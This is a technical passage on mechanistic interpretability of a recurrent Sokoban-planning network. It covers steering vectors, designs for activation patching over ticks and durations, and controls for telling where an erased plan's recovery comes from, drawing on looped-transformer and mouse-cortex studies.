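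The ResNet's results also count against the explanation by time, since edits to its first layer were very successful even though they leave the most computation before the action. But each ResNet block adds its output to its input, so a vector added early can remain in the sum until the end, whereas a ConvLSTM cell can discard it through its forget gate.

The next-action channels probably have near-perfect scores partly because the network has little time to repair the edit. The rest of the pattern seems to depend more on what each part of the network does and how precisely the edit targets it. The 99.7% score is also weak evidence of planning, because changing the values that the action head reads would change the next move even in a network without a plan.

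### Two unfinished paths, written once

In the earlier example of two unfinished paths to a target, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote to the hidden state only once, before the first tick. The longer route has 13 squares and the shorter one has 7. Each was missing two squares, so the longer route started with 11 in place and the shorter one with 5.

The agent chose the longer route. It usually finds the shortest one, so the initial state had changed its choice. The network received the board again at every tick, but this did not restore the shorter route.

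This shows that a single intervention can have a lasting effect, even when it favours an inferior plan. It supports the explanation that the earlier steering faded because the unedited squares conflicted with it. Here nearly the whole route was in place, and the extension kernels and the competition between directions, which often undo an edit, completed and maintained the route. The starting state led the network to settle into one attractor instead of another.

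However, the experiment was easier than replacing a plan in the middle of a level. The hidden state is empty at the start of an episode, so the longer route had to compete only with the other unfinished path and whatever the encoder added. Later, it would also have to compete with an established plan in all three layers. Even at the start, the longer route lost when one more of its squares was missing. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network selects whichever plan is closer to completion, regardless of length. A researcher who wrote half of the longer route might therefore see it disappear and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use those channels for planning.

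### Changing the plan or driving each move

Repeated steering may control the agent's moves one at a time without changing its plan. On an Agent-Shortcut level, the "never" vectors could make every step towards the short path unattractive. The agent would then take the only other path, and each repetition would keep it from turning back. Such steering also succeeds in the ResNet, so it doesn't require a plan stored across steps.

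In the main experiments, the direction vectors mark only the first square of the long route, so the agent has to find the rest of the way itself. This doesn't require much planning, because the agent has few choices left when the short route is suppressed and only one other route is available.

The comparison with random vectors also doesn't establish that the vector changes a plan. It shows that the vector's direction matters as well as its size and location, but a vector that meant "go left now" would also outperform a random one without affecting a plan.

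Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan after four environment steps, with and without steering. In their examples, the steered agent's decoded plan follows the long route. This is almost inevitable on the squares where the researchers added vectors, because the probe detects those same vectors. The squares further along the long route are more informative. The researchers added nothing there, so a changed plan on those squares shows that the edit affected more than the squares where it was made.

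Even this doesn't fully answer the objection, because after four steps the agent may already have entered the long path. An agent pushed there one move at a time would also plan the rest of its route from there. The decoded plan would be stronger evidence if it changed before the first move that differs from the unsteered run. It would also help to know how often the plan changed across all 200 levels, beyond the examples Bush and colleagues show.

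The Cutoff levels provide a better reply. The researchers marked only the corridor entrance, which the agent should step onto later, and left the near box's square alone. A simple pull towards the entrance could have made the agent push the box straight onto the target and block the corridor. Instead, the agent often moved the box out of the way first. Marking a later move had changed an earlier one on a different square, as one would expect if the agent uses the marks as parts of a plan.

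After the steering stopped, the agent still had to walk through the corridor and deal with the far box. It solved the level without further edits, so the researchers can't have driven those later moves one by one. But by then the corridor was open on the board, and the network could have planned the remaining moves from the new observation even if its hidden state kept nothing of the edit.

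## Patching designs that vary the tick and the duration

A steering vector is a probe's estimate of how a network represents a planned move. Activation patching doesn't need this estimate because it copies activations from a donor run in which the network formed the other plan itself. In a recurrent network, the researcher has to choose which tick to copy from, which tick to copy to, and how long the patch lasts. A poor choice of any of these can make the patch fail even if it copied the plan.

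Liang and colleagues describe these choices for their looped transformers. A donor state can come from another example, another position in the sequence or another pass. A single-site patch overwrites the state at one point within a pass, such as the input to the first layer. A multi-site patch overwrites it at several points in the same pass, which stops the layers in between from undoing the patch. A sustained patch continues over later passes.

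The DRC allows the same choices. Call the run that receives the patch the recipient run. Let $s_C^{\,k}$ be the activations of a group of channels *C* at tick *k* in that run, and $d_C^{\,j}$ the same channels at tick *j* in the donor run. The patch sets

$$s_C^{\,k} \leftarrow d_C^{\,j}$$

A single-site patch might overwrite only one layer's output state, while a multi-site patch might overwrite the output and cell states of all three layers.

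### A donor patch at one tick

In the basic design, the researcher replaces the activations in *C* with the donor's at tick *k*, lets the network run freely, and records whether the agent makes the donor's move, the recipient's move or another move. If it makes the donor's move, the copied activations were enough to change its choice, given the rest of the recipient's hidden state. Other moves should be counted separately, because a patch that merely disrupts the agent also stops it from making the recipient's move. If the agent still makes the recipient's move, the channels may be irrelevant, the network may have overwritten the patched values, or other copies of the old plan may have outweighed them.

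Other copies probably explain a null result in Liang and Pan (2026), *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* They studied CODI, a method that trains a language model to reason in a short series of hidden vectors, called latent steps, instead of in words. Their small transformer takes six latent steps before it answers. In the simplest task, it must multiply the first two of three numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, taking the remainder after division by 50 each time.

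Liang and Pan changed the second number, which made the intermediate result wrong, and then copied activations from the correct run at one position:

| Patched position | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 100% |
| Latent step 1 | about 80% |
| Latent step 2 | about 70% |
| Latent steps 3 to 6 | 0% |

They conclude that the important computation happens early, but they could decode the intermediate result at all six steps. When they let the answer position read from only one latent step, any one of steps 1 to 4 recovered most of the accuracy. So steps 3 and 4 hold a usable copy of the result, even though patching them had no effect. A likely reason is that the answer position could also read steps 1 and 2, which still held the wrong result. CODI keeps its earlier states available, unlike the DRC, which overwrites them.

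A one-tick patch can also seem to vanish because its effect has moved. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested two small networks that solve grid puzzles by repeatedly updating their states, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Both have a high-level state and a low-level state, and they update the low-level one several times for each high-level update. Instead of copying from a donor, the researchers added random noise to one cell of the grid at one update. They then measured how much of the resulting change lay near that cell. For TRM's high-level state, the shares were:

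| Task | What counts as near | Expected by chance | Within the same cycle | Across cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Up to one step along the path | 2.6% | 58.0% | 3.9% |
| Sudoku | The same 3×3 box | 11.1% | 19.3% | 21.0% |
| ARC-AGI (coloured pattern puzzles) | The same coloured object | 31.4% | 75.4% | 43.4% |

In the maze, a researcher who checked only the neighbouring cells in a later cycle would have found almost nothing, even if the change had spread over the whole board. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total change grew or shrank.

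### Sustaining the patch

A sustained patch overwrites *C* at every tick in a chosen window. The researcher can replay the donor, copying its value from the matching tick each time, or hold a single donor value throughout. Replay suits the DRC better because some of its channels act at particular ticks. The grid-next-action channels pick out the next move at the second tick of each environment step, so holding a value from the first tick would keep an outdated move in place.

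Comparing a sustained patch with a one-tick patch can show whether the network undoes the change. Wang and Reid (*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, 2026) made this comparison in Ouro, which runs a stack of 48 layers four times. For each word, they computed a direction in the hidden state from the average effect of small changes on later output. On prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept, such as a country, they replaced the state's value along that concept's direction with one for another concept. A trial succeeded if the answer changed to match the new concept.

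| Patched loops | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

In Qwen3.6-27B, a conventional transformer that runs each layer once, the same method succeeded in 42% of trials.

The early and late patches failed for different reasons. When a patch in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically ranked 7th among the possible next words at the end of that loop but fell to 44th by loop 4, while the original answer returned to first. Ouro receives the text only once, so the later loops must have rebuilt the original answer from parts of the state that the patch left alone. When a patch in loop 4 failed, there was no later loop to undo it. The original answer already ranked first when the loop began and was too firmly established to displace, so the patch raised the new answer only to 11th.

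A failed early patch doesn't always mean that the network recovered, as experiments on Huginn show. Huginn runs a four-layer core repeatedly, 16 times in these experiments. Wang and Reid computed word directions for several target points along the run, and each set of directions worked only in a window of the last two or so passes before its target. Patching only the last window succeeded in 13% of trials, the same rate as patching the last three together, while patching only the second-to-last succeeded in 3%. The earlier patch may have failed because its direction no longer represented the concept in later passes, whether or not the network repaired anything.

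With replay, the patched channels match the donor because the researcher set them to, so the evidence has to come from parts of the network that the patch doesn't touch. Liang and colleagues trained two networks to follow a list of relations between entities. In one of them, the intermediate answers move along the sequence, so that the entity reached after the fifth relation appears at the fifth relation's position. They replaced the state at that position with the state from a donor that had the same relations but a different starting entity, and did so on every pass from the third to the fifteenth and last.

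After the last pass, the sixth position held the donor's next entity in 90.6% of 64 queries. The fourteenth position still followed the donor in 71.9%, and the final answer did in 73.4%. The patch did not cover those later positions, so the network had computed their entities from the inserted one. In the DRC, a researcher could similarly patch only the start of a route and check whether the plan also changed further along.

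### Swapping two ticks of one run

The donor can also be the same run at another tick. The board and the task are then identical, and the swap changes only how far the computation has progressed.

Liang and colleagues made a swap of this kind when they gave a relation its later, used state. In the same network, which holds the current entity at one fixed position, they also tried states from one to four passes after the relation's turn. The network skipped that relation and applied the next one. In the opposite test, they restored the earlier state of the relation just applied, and the network applied that relation again.

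On inputs no longer than those in training, each test worked in all 58 cases where the predicted outcome differed from the normal one. On longer inputs, at a relation beyond the trained range, skipping worked in 54 of 58 cases and repeating in 54 of 59. A state from four passes later still made the network skip only one relation, so the state seems to have marked the relation as used without indicating which pass the network had reached.

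A similar swap, proposed here, could show where the DRC stores the benefit of thinking steps. The researcher would let the agent take six thinking steps on a level, save its state, and then restart the level without thinking steps but with the saved values in the path channels. If the solve rate on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 80.5%, those channels would carry about five sixths of the 4.7-point gain from thinking steps. Copying the whole saved state would reproduce the run with thinking steps, so it provides the reference value.

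These swaps are harder to interpret after the agent has moved, because the later state belongs to a different board and no longer includes the completed moves.

### Swapping examples at the same tick

In this design, each run donates its state to another run at the same tick. The test is most informative when the patch should produce an outcome that neither run would produce alone, as in the entity swap by Liang and colleagues. On inputs longer than any in training, their network applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, which was beyond the trained range. In Sokoban, a researcher could copy the donor's state only at the squares on one box's route, and predict that the agent will push that box as in the donor run and the other boxes as in the recipient run.

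A donor run can also solve the same problem under easier conditions. Liang and colleagues gave the network pairs of inputs with the same starting entity and first 19 relations, but one input in each pair had ten more relations. Averaged over relations 12 to 19, the network took the correct step in only 5.5% of cases on the longer input, compared with 84.0% on the shorter one. When they copied the state of the entity's position from the shorter run into the longer run just before each step, accuracy rose to 83.6%. They changed nothing else, so most of the fault lay in that one position's state.

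Patching in both directions guards against mistaking a general bias toward one action for a transfer between runs. Suppose patches from "up" runs make the agent go up in 80% of "right" runs, while the reverse patches make it go right in only 10% of "up" runs. The agent may then simply go up whenever something disturbs its state.

### Holding later states at recorded values

The researcher can patch *C* at tick *k* and then hold another group of channels, *B*, at the values they had in the undisturbed recipient run. The patch can then affect the readout only through routes that avoid *B*. To block the recomputation of *C*, by contrast, the researcher holds *C* itself.

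Liang and colleagues used a version of this without a donor. From the thirteenth pass on, they held every relation's state at its value from that pass, and the network's attention stayed on the thirteenth relation for the remaining passes. The network therefore needs the relations' states to change in order to advance through the list. They also swapped states and attention queries from other passes into the position that holds the entity. Over 32 such interventions, attention moved in only 0.9% of cases to the relation selected in the donor pass.

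Holding *B* stops it from compensating for an ablation, but after a patch it also makes *B* repeat the recipient's old plan at every tick. Suppose *C* and *B* each add 1 to the score of the move they represent. If the researcher patches *C* from "right" to "up" while holding *B* at "right", the two moves tie, and the patch may look ineffective even though *C* has as much influence as *B*.

Four runs separate the contributions of *B* and *C*, one for each combination of recipient and donor values. If the score for "up" rises by 1 when either group alone takes the donor's values and by 2 when both do, their effects are additive. If it rises only when both do, the patch on *C* alone was failing because *B* still had the recipient's values.

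### Patching the whole hidden state

Before interpreting a failed patch on a few channels, the researcher should copy the donor's entire hidden state at the same tick. If this leaves the agent's move unchanged, no smaller patch at that tick can be expected to succeed. If copying the whole state transfers the donor's move in 60% of cases and copying only the box-movement channels does so in 45%, those channels achieve three quarters of the full patch's effect. If the full patch transfers the move in only 4% of cases, a failed patch on the box-movement channels is uninformative.

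This is an upper bound in practice, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed. For example, the donor's entity channels might mark a wall that doesn't exist on the recipient's board, which would weaken a plan that would otherwise have succeeded. A smaller patch that excludes those channels could then do better than the full one.

The hidden state and the input injected at later ticks together determine what the network does next. If patching the whole state fails, the complementary patch keeps the recipient's hidden state and switches to the donor's input from tick *k* on. Wang and Reid did this in Huginn, which receives the encoded prompt at every pass. Partway through a run, they replaced that encoding with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those with only the last few of the 16 passes left. The old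 answer faded within about two passes, so Huginn's hidden state retains very little that the input doesn't keep supplying.

Replacing the input was also gentler than weakening it. When Wang and Reid scaled the encoding down to a quarter of its strength or less, none of the eight test prompts kept its original next word, even when only the last four passes had the weaker input. That result alone could mean either that the network needs the information in the input or that it fails when the signal is unusually weak. The switch between prompts supports the first explanation, because both encodings had normal strength.

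### Matching runs by stage

Two runs at the same tick can be at different stages of planning. Suppose the donor's route is short and complete after tick 4, while the recipient's is long and complete only after tick 10. If the researcher patches at tick 6, a finished plan replaces a half-finished one. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC favours whichever route is closer to completion, so the agent might follow the donor's plan for that reason alone. If the runs were reversed, the agent might not follow the unfinished donor plan, even though the patch covered the right channels.

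A difference of one pass can have a large effect. When Liang and colleagues ran one position a pass ahead of the others, the next entity's highest average probability at any later point fell from 0.777 to 0.040, even though the run, the position and the content were all correct.

The receiving part of the network also has to be ready. Another test inserted an entity that the network could normally use, but reset the next position to its state before any processing. The score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.057, even though the reset position still clearly encoded the right relation.

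Liang and colleagues started the sustained patches described earlier at a set stage, the pass where the average probability of the preceding entity first reached 0.5. This was the third pass for position 5 and the eighth for position 12. For each position, they used the same starting pass for all 64 queries, so it may have been early for some and late for others. But since each donor had the same relations as its recipient, the donor and recipient runs were probably at similar stages.

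In the DRC, a researcher could match ticks like this:

1. Decode the route from both runs after every tick.
2. For each tick, record what share of the final route is in place.
3. For a patch at tick *k*, choose the donor tick with the closest share.
4. Among similar candidates, use only ticks with the same place in the environment step, so that a first tick replaces a first tick.

In the example above, donor tick 4 matches recipient tick 10, and both are the first tick of an environment step. Decoding can be wrong, so it helps to report the results with and without this adjustment. If the patch works only when the donor is further along, its success may depend on the plan's completeness rather than its route.

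### States the network never visits

A patch can combine two normal states into one that never occurs in normal runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose the network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal states. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape of normal states, the exception being boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes.

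Patching single channels of the DRC changes coordinates in this way. For example, L0H2 and L1H17 mark a push down with opposite signs. Patching only one of them may make the two channels conflict more than they ever do in normal play.

Grant and colleagues call such a state harmless if the unusual part has no effect on the computation in question. But it can also activate what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in normal runs. They build a small network with two classes of input, A and B, and add the average difference between the classes to the B states. Both B states then produce the answer A, so the patch looks successful. But one of them does so only through a unit that stays at zero for every normal input of either class. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the patch had revealed how the network recognises A, although the network never uses that unit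 for it.

A patch may also do no visible harm on the test inputs but change the output on others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far patched states lie from normal ones and testing the patch in several contexts.

A patch can do damage even when its content is right, as happened in the network of Liang and colleagues. At the twelfth position, they inserted states from donors that had reached the correct entity by a different route. The probability of the correct next entity fell from its normal 0.745 to 0.344. With donors that had reached a different entity, it fell to 0.038. More than half of that second drop could therefore come from the disruption caused by patching rather than from the change of entity.

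A sustained patch increases the risk because it keeps restoring a mismatch that the network might otherwise resolve. Suppose two channels, *p* and *q*, always agree in normal runs, and a third number accumulates their disagreement:

$$m^{n+1} = 0.5\,m^n + \lvert p^n - q^n \rvert$$

In normal runs, *m* is 0. If a patch makes the channels differ by 1 for only one tick, *m* goes to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the patch lasts four ticks, *m* goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. A unit that activates only when *m* exceeds 1.8 would stay inactive after the one-tick patch but activate at the fourth tick of the longer one. The longer patch might then change the agent's move through a pathway that the one-tick patch did not affect.

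To check for this, the researcher can record many undisturbed runs and measure how far each patched state lies from the nearest recorded state. The distance between separate undisturbed runs serves as the baseline. If longer patches increase both the effect and the distance, their extra success is weaker evidence about the plan.

### A grid of starting ticks and durations for DRC(3,3)

Varying a patch's starting tick and duration can show whether the DRC keeps a patched plan, overwrites it or never uses it. The design below is a proposal, and all its results are hypothetical. It covers three environment steps, or nine ticks. A one-tick patch can start at any of nine ticks, a two-tick patch at any of eight, and so on up to a single nine-tick patch, which makes 45 windows.

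1. Choose 500 pairs of levels. The recipient's level has two open routes. The donor's level is identical except for a wall that blocks the route the agent usually takes.
2. Make the first two environment steps thinking steps, so that the board stays the same for nine ticks and the agent first moves after tick 9.
3. Keep only pairs in which this first move differs between the unpatched runs, and check that their decoded plans are at similar stages.
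4. For each window, replay the donor's values in all 20 box-movement channels at every tick of the window. Overwrite both the cell state and the output state as soon as each layer has updated.
5. Record how often the agent makes the donor's move.

Both routes are open on the recipient's board, so the board doesn't rule out the donor's plan. The patch covers all 20 channels because a narrow intervention is easy to undo. In Ouro, Wang and Reid removed the direction of one concept in the second loop, and all 42 answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed the state, only 6 stayed correct. Removing ten directions for random words left at least 87% of answers correct in every model they tested.

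Three other patches use the same windows. The null patch copies the recipient's own recorded values back into the box-movement channels, which should change nothing. If anything changes, the code has an error, perhaps one that carries values from one tick into the next. The random-channel patch copies 20 channels drawn at random from the 29 entity and unlabelled ones. Since the two boards differ by only one wall, these channels may hardly differ between them, so the researcher should scale the difference up to the size of the box-movement patch. The whole-state patch gives the upper bound for each window.

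With 45 tests at the 5% level, about two windows would appear significant even if the patch had no effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 90%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0011. With 500 levels and donor moves in about 5% of control runs, a difference of roughly 4.5 percentage points would just reach that threshold.

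Because the windows overlap, their results are correlated, and a permutation test loses less power. For each level, the researcher randomly decides whether to swap the results of the box-movement and random-channel patches in all 45 windows at once. After going through every level, they record the largest difference in any window, then repeat the process 10,000 times. A window in the real data counts as significant if its difference exceeds the largest difference in at least 95% of the repetitions.

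Simple rules generate an example of what the grid could show. Let *q* be the probability that the agent will make the donor's move, starting at 0. At every tick when the box-movement channels hold the donor's plan, *q* moves halfway to 1. When they hold the recipient's plan, it moves halfway to 0. The move depends on *q* after tick 8, because the grid-next-action channels pick it out then. There are three cases:

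- **Storage.** The channels keep the donor's plan after the patch ends.
- **Recomputation.** The network restores the recipient's plan at the first tick after the patch ends.
- **Irrelevance.** The channels don't influence the move, so *q* stays at 0.

The table shows hypothetical percentages of donor moves for some of the 45 windows, leaving out any moves that would also occur in the control:

| Case | First patched tick | 1 tick | 2 ticks | 3 ticks | 6 ticks | 9 ticks |
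|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Storage | 4 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 | – |
| Storage | 7 | 75 | 75 | 75 | – | – |
| Storage | 9 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Recomputation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
| Recomputation | 4 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 97 | – |
| Recomputation | 7 | 25 | 75 | 75 | – | – |
| Recomputation | 9 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevance | 1, 4, 7 or 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

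If the network stores the plan, only the patch's starting tick matters. If it recomputes the plan, the patch has to last long enough to influence other channels and continue until shortly before the network chooses its move. Patching only tick 1 would show almost no difference between a network that recomputes the plan and one where the patched channels are irrelevant, although patching all nine ticks separates the two completely. A patch at tick 9 has no effect on the move in any of these cases because it comes too late.

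A zero effect from patching the box-movement channels is evidence that they are irrelevant only in windows where patching the whole state succeeds. If the whole-state patch also fails in the early windows, the injected board overrides any plan the researcher inserts there, so only the later windows can show whether the channels matter.

The storage pattern could also arise if a short patch switches the whole network to the donor's route, and other channels then maintain that route and keep writing it back into the box-movement channels. To test this, the researcher can patch the donor's values at ticks 1 to 3 and then replay the recipient's own values in the box-movement channels from tick 4 on. If the agent still makes the donor's move, other parts of the hidden state were carrying the donor's plan by tick 4.

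## Finding where the recovery comes from

When an erased plan returns, other parts of the hidden state may have held a copy of it, or the network may have computed it again from the board. The network may also have settled back into an attractor it had only briefly left. If the environment was responding to the agent's moves, later boards may have steered the disturbed run back to the original plan. A researcher can tell these sources apart by blocking each one or changing what it would restore.

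### A control for each source

| Possible source | Control | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies | Ablate the suspected copies together with the component | Recovery stops, but continues when the researcher ablates as many unrelated channels instead |
| Recomputation from the input | Withhold the encoded board after the ablation, or swap it for another | Recovery stops, or the plan that returns fits the new board |
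| Attractor dynamics | Push the state by different amounts, in directions that carry the plan and directions that don't | The plan returns after small pushes and jumps to another complete plan after large ones |
| The environment | Replay recorded observations, or freeze the board with thinking steps | Recovery happens only when the environment responds to the agent |

Withholding the board can destroy a plan even without an ablation. Wang and Reid changed Huginn's outputs in otherwise undisturbed runs by weakening the injected prompt. The researcher should therefore also withhold the board from an unablated copy of the agent. If that copy keeps its plan and the ablated one fails to recover, the missing board explains the failure. If both lose their plans, the test is uninformative.

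Freezing the board with thinking steps is a weaker control because the network still receives the same board at every tick. Recovery during thinking steps rules out changes in the environment as the source, but the network could still have recomputed the plan from that board.

Researchers could separate memory from recomputation, without withholding anything from the agent, by using a level on which it can hold either of two plans. Taufeeque and colleagues got the DRC to choose different routes on the same board by starting it with different unfinished paths. Researchers could do the same, wait until each run has a complete route, and then erase that route from the box-movement channels. Both runs have the same board, so the board doesn't show which route was erased. If each run regains its own route, the choice survived elsewhere in the hidden state. If both end up with the same route, the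 network probably worked it out again from the board.

Replaying recorded observations can leak the plan to the network, because the recorded boards come from the undisturbed run and show the boxes moving along the original route. After two recorded pushes to the right, the network can extend the path from the box's new position, even if the disturbed agent would never have made those pushes. Recovery during thinking steps is better evidence that the network restored the plan by itself.

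The sources can also compensate for each other. Suppose an erased plan returns in 95% of runs. That rate drops only to 90% when the researcher also ablates the copies, or to 92% when the researcher withholds the board instead, but it drops to 5% when the researcher does both. Either control alone would suggest that the blocked source hardly matters, but the two sources together account for nearly all the recovery.

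### Silencing premotor cortex in mice

Neuroscientists have applied several of these controls to mice that plan a movement and remember it for a second or two. In Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, a mouse uses its whiskers to feel whether a pole is in a front or back position, waits 1.7 seconds, and then licks left or right for water. The anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) is a premotor region present in both hemispheres. Its neurons fire at different rates before left and right licks, and this difference is called selectivity. Researchers silence ALM with light in mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light.

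The task withholds the input during the delay so that the mouse has to remember its choice. If the plan returns after silencing, it probably came from somewhere else in the brain.

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced ALM on one or both sides. The activity that prepares the lick returned after one-sided silencing, but selectivity did not return after two-sided silencing. When they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, each hemisphere could still maintain its activity independently. So each hemisphere can store the plan, and after one-sided silencing the intact one supplies it to the other.

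Chen and colleagues measured how complete the recovery was after brief one-sided silencing. By the end of the delay, selectivity had recovered to an average of 2.24 spikes per second, 78% of the 2.87 in undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly in 77.3% of trials after silencing and 83.9% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about four fifths of their advantage over chance.

These averages combine mice that differed widely. Chen and colleagues recorded both hemispheres at once and measured each one's modularity, meaning how much selectivity it kept while they silenced the other. In some sessions, both hemispheres kept most of their selectivity. In others, silencing the left ALM abolished selectivity on the right, while silencing the right ALM had little effect on the left. In these asymmetric sessions, selectivity did not recover when they silenced the left ALM.

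Before the silencing, decoders could predict the lick from either hemisphere. But one hemisphere's copy of the choice could restore the other's only if it survived while the other was silenced. Similarly, decoding a planned push from a second channel in the DRC doesn't show that the channel could restore it. The researcher also has to check that the second channel still holds the push while the first is ablated.

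The task influenced which hemisphere depended on the other. The pole was normally on the mouse's right, and touch on that side reaches the left hemisphere first. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the asymmetry reversed.

### How a copy can survive and still help

An intact hemisphere has to ignore the silenced one during the disturbance, yet the silenced one has to follow the intact one afterwards. To see how both could happen, Chen and colleagues fitted a model to undisturbed trials. If *x* is the strength of the choice signal in one hemisphere and *y* its strength in the other, then

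$$x_{t+1} = \alpha\,x_t + \beta\,y_t$$

where β can take one value when *x* is strong and another when it is weak. The fitted influence of the other hemisphere was smaller when *x* was strong. Chen and colleagues call this state-dependent gating.

An invented example shows what gating contributes. Both hemispheres start at 1, and a researcher holds one at 0 for three time steps. With gating, α is 0.9, and β is 0.5 when *x* is below 0.6 and 0.1 when *x* is above it.

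| Influence of the other hemisphere | Intact hemisphere when silencing ends | Both hemispheres after they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Always strong (α = 0.5, β = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Always weak (α = 0.9, β = 0.1) | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Gated | 0.73 | 0.64 |

If the hemispheres influence each other strongly, damage to one spreads to the other. Weak influence protects the undamaged copy but restores less of the signal. Gating protects that copy and then restores most of what the damaged hemisphere lost.

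Chen and colleagues also tested gating directly by silencing one side late in the delay. The other side lost more selectivity in trials where its choice signal had been weak, as gating predicts. The difference was only just significant (one-tailed *p* < 0.05), but the model's estimates from undisturbed trials also predicted which sessions would recover best.

### Return to one of two end points

The other hemisphere supplies the plan, but that doesn't explain how either hemisphere maintains it, which Inagaki and colleagues investigated in a 2019 *Nature* paper. The Simons Foundation's *How the Brain Holds On to Working Memory* (2019) illustrates the possibilities with a ball. A continuous attractor is like flat ground, where the ball stays wherever someone puts it, so a disturbance would leave the activity at a new level. If there are two discrete attractors, the ball rolls into one of two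 valleys, and after a disturbance the activity should return to its old level or go all the way to the other one.

Inagaki and colleagues found two end points, one for each lick direction. The activity moved towards one of them during the delay and usually returned to it after a brief disturbance. Occasionally the disturbance sent the activity to the other end point, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction. They also found no sign that individual neurons sustained the activity by responding more slowly, so it is more likely that the connections between neurons sustained it.

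If recovery came only from surviving copies, the circuit would either restore the old choice or fail to recover it. The wrong licks show that the circuit can jump to the other choice, so it also has a second stable state. In the DRC, a researcher could look for such a jump by varying the size of the push, as with the recovery curves, and decoding the plan afterwards. If noise in other directions fades while an equally large change to the plan persists, the network corrects irrelevant disturbances but cannot recover its previous plan.

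If activity returns to an end point, that doesn't show which part of the circuit the plan came from. Chen and colleagues trained recurrent networks with two modules on the mouse task, and some had discrete attractors but didn't recover when one module was silenced. Attractors and surviving copies of the plan therefore need separate tests.

### When other regions are involved

Recovery can also give clues about a region's role. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* (Thomas, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that quick recovery after disturbing one region suggests that other regions hold the same information, while a lasting effect means the region probably helps to determine the choice. In mice, briefly silencing one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain region, persistently shifted choice activity in ALM. The mice licked more often towards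 the silenced side long after the silencing ended.

Two cautions apply to this inference. In a system with two attractors, a strong enough disturbance to any region can have a lasting effect, so the disturbances being compared have to be similar in size. The bias was also larger when the researchers silenced the colliculus later in the delay. The colliculus may matter more at that point, but the circuit also had less time to recover before the lick.

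Joint silencing can fail to stop recovery if the researcher misses a source. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* describes an experiment in which disrupting the cerebellum's output disrupted preparatory activity in ALM. It returned rapidly once the disruption ended. The researchers suspected that the other side was restoring the activity, but disrupting both sides did not prevent the recovery. They suggest that other brain regions keep track of whether a reward is coming and use this information to restart the activity.

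### What does not carry over to trained networks

The biggest difference is that the DRC receives the board at every tick, whereas the mouse has no pole to feel again after two-sided silencing. If the DRC's plan returns after a researcher has ablated every copy, this doesn't show that the copies were unimportant, because they may have restored the plan after the original ablation, with the DRC recomputing it from the board only once they were gone.

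Trained networks may also lack separate modules like the two hemispheres. The networks that Chen and colleagues trained recovered as the mice did only if the connections between modules started out weaker than those within each module, training left the connections between modules unchanged, and the units were nonlinear. Under these conditions, the networks developed gating without any silencing during training. The DRC has no such protected modules, and its layers feed one another at every tick, so damage to one copy of a plan can easily reach the others.

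A brain can also change its connections during an experiment. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, Sato and colleagues silenced part of the secondary motor cortex on one side. On the first day, this severely impaired eye movements to the opposite side. Over the following days, the mice regained the movements despite the silencing, but lost them again when the researchers silenced both sides. This kind of recovery requires learning, so it can't occur in a network whose weights are fixed during testing.

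Other differences make the controls easier to run on a network than in a mouse. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, describe how hard it is to target the specific neurons that form an attractor. In the DRC, a researcher can change any value exactly. They can also run the same level twice with only the ablation differing, whereas mouse experiments have to average over trials that were never identical.

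### Finding the backups by removing the primary components

To ablate the copies of a plan together, a researcher has to know which components hold them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such components in language models. The method is to remove a known set of components and look for others that become more important as a result.

They test it on a well-studied task in GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, are largely responsible for producing the name. Researchers had already identified eight backup heads that take over when these three are ablated. Ablating the three only lowers the score margin between the right and wrong name from 2.57 to 2.29.

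Let *S* be the set of primary components and *u* a candidate backup. Write $\mathcal{E}(u)$ for the size of the change in the output when the researcher ablates *u* alone, and $\mathcal{E}(u\mid S)$ for the change when *S* is already gone. The score is the growth

$$G_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u\mid S) - \mathcal{E}(u)$$

A component that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is, while a backup that does nothing until the primary components are gone scores high. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can't always distinguish such a backup from a component that never does anything.

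The researchers ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked how well each method placed the eight known backups at the top. The table gives each method's AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing:

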